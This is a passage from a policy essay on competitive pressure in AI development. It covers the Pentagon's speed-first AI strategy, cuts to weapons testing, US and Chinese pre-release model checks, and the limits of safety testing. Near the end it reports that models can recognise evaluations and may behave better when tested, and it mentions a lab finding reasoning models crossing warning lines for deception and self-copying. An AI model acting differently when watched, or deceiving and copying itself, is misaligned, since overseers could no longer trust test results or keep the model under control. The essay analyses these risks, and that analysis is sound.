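*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, covers firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. They are certain to do so if neither trusts the other to be rational. With moderate trust, learning slightly sooner can do harm, because each firm then waits for the other to stop first.

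Applied to governments, these results suggest that a secret programme is more dangerous than an open subsidy of the same size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy. A government can also do harm by spreading its money too widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers moves spending towards speed.

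Few experiments have tested this on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 participants play a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

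The researchers had predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but players facing a maximum of 60 percent behaved like those facing 90 percent. An opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. If this result holds, helping a follower catch up might make it take fewer risks, contrary to the 2013 model. But the researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and volunteers playing a game may not behave like a defence ministry.

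### Speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy

The United States is the clearest example of a government choosing speed. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy as a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define alignment, which in AI research means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. He may have meant agreement between offices, but he put speed first in either case.

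The strategy turns this preference into rules:

- The military should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying them.
- Seven priority projects report their speed of deployment to senior officials every month, and the users of each project had to give a first demonstration within six months.
- Test and evaluation appears in a list of "blockers", next to contracting and hiring rules.
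- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

Hegseth also called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The unclassified strategy requires measures of speed, use, effect on missions and the objectivity of answers, but not of how often the systems fail, though its classified annexes might require this too. A project manager can therefore earn credit for speed but not for care, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this arrangement will reduce quality.

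Hegseth's case for speed has some merit. An army that adopts useful tools late may lose soldiers as a result, and troops who try a system in exercises can find faults that a laboratory would miss. The strategy calls for their feedback within days. But field feedback works best for frequent faults, and a targeting system that fails once in ten thousand uses could pass every exercise and then kill the wrong person.

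The 30-day rule also leaves little time for a full test. Suppose a proper test takes 90 days and a supplier releases a new model every 60 days. The military would deploy the first model on day 30 and replace it on day 90, the day its test results arrived. The same would happen with each later model.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

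The pressure for speed has continued. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo setting deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed creating it.

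### Fewer testers for more weapons

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of failures, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025, seven months before the AI strategy. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that some of the office's work was redundant and got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results of the cuts.

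| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per authorised post | 2.1 | 5.8, then 3.8 |

The office had filled only 106 of the 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so fewer staff were lost than the table implies. GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to 89 posts before the cuts, probably because it leaves out units the office later abolished. One of the two abolished directorates had handled emerging technologies, which matters for AI.

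The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the office's support contract stopped. The shorter list of programmes is weaker evidence of harm, because some left it after finishing their tests or being cancelled.

Hegseth openly defended this kind of trade-off. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." It also notes that GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people who would have found such a case have left.

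The clearest link between haste and weaker testing is the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route, which lets programmes skip some of the traditional steps. The route falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts were on the office's list, and staff feared that the armed services might use the route to avoid legally required tests.

The public can also see less of the testing. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of Congress wrote that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Warren is a political opponent of Hegseth, but this claim is easy to check.

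AI did not cause these cuts. Hegseth justified them as a saving of $300 million a year, and they affected the testing of tanks and aircraft as much as software. But they left fewer people to test AI weapons just as the strategy called for more of these weapons.

### Who can hold back a private model?

American policy on private AI models has moved the other way. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded a rule that required developers to share safety test results with the government, as Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

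On June 2 Trump signed an order telling the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary system for examining models before release, as Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government's review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) welcomed the structure but criticised the decision not to make it mandatory.

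It stopped looking voluntary ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the company had to withdraw them. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, news came that officials had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

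The government can therefore stop or delay a release in practice, though it had no system for doing so a year earlier. Urgency strengthened checking in this case because officials feared what the model could do, as well as falling behind.

But nobody outside the process can say which test result would stop a model. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but had not published it by October 13. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

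Secrecy makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the Center for American Progress warns that a president could favour one company over another. The think tank, a firm critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials have a good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, since developers could train on them, but that doesn't explain why they hide the rules about who must take it and what happens after a failure. By contrast, the FDA published its standard for the Covid vaccines before it had seen their final results.

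### What China tests before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A February 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks. A company assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90 percent. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

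These numbers are published, and a regulator can keep a service that misses them off the market. Outsiders know less about the American system. But the first risk category listed is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could score very well and still be good at breaking into computers. The company can also run the test itself.

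China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee published in 2024 and updated in 2025, does cover cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

The most informative Chinese tests of severe risks have come from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed yellow lines, which serve as warnings, and red lines, beyond which a developer should suspend work. The laboratory then tested recent models for abilities such as hacking, deception and self-copying. None crossed a red line, but several reasoning models crossed yellow lines for deception or self-copying. The publication of these results is evidence that state funding does not always suppress bad news. However, the laboratory has no power to stop other developers from releasing their models.

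Much less is known about military testing. The 2023 rules cover services for the public, so they exclude systems the army uses itself. The army publishes no regular test results, and China has no public equivalent of GAO's reports on weapons. In 2021 Beijing told other governments that humans should keep control of military AI, but that does not show that China tests these systems. The state of China's missile silos is disputed, which suggests that outsiders could learn little about a faulty AI system.

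### Would the pressure exist without the state?

Private competition can produce a race without public money, and the 2013 model includes no government. *Racing to Ruin* quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubting that anyone could enforce such a deal. In September Amodei publicly called for slower development. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible.

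If companies already feel this pressure, a state programme may add little to it. The state can increase hostility and secrecy, but it can also make all domestic rivals slow down at once, which no company can do. Critics warn that such intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

Companies sometimes resist competitive pressure as well. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after it fell short of the company's standards in internal safety tests. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it could decide differently next time. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly rejected an AI system on similar grounds, and managers get no credit for doing so under its strategy.

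Governments also pay for testing. Britain has had a national institute for testing advanced AI since 2023, and Germany is planning one. LawAI says the German institute's scope is unsettled, because the decision to create it seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while officials have since described a broader role. Such institutes counter the pressure to rush if they last. The Pentagon's testing office had a legal mandate, four decades of experience and direct access to Congress, but a single memo still cut about three-quarters of its posts.

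### Why a model is harder to check than a fab

Engineers agree on what a fab's yield is, but nobody knows how to measure the probability that an AI is safe, which the race model calls *s*. A hacking test, a list of forbidden questions and an exercise with soldiers each cover one kind of failure, and a good result on one is weak evidence that the AI would do well on the others.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a single agreed test. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be about 3,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Running that many on a computer costs far less than processing as many wafers in a fab, but only if the answers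 can be judged automatically.

Unlike a chip, an AI model can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

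Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a failure rate of 2 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10 percent. More time and staff, the usual remedies for hasty testing, don't correct this error unless testers also make the tests more like real work or study the model's internal calculations.

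They could also watch the model in ordinary use to find faults. A review that ends before release can't include this, and a military that replaces its models every few months would have little time to do it afterwards.
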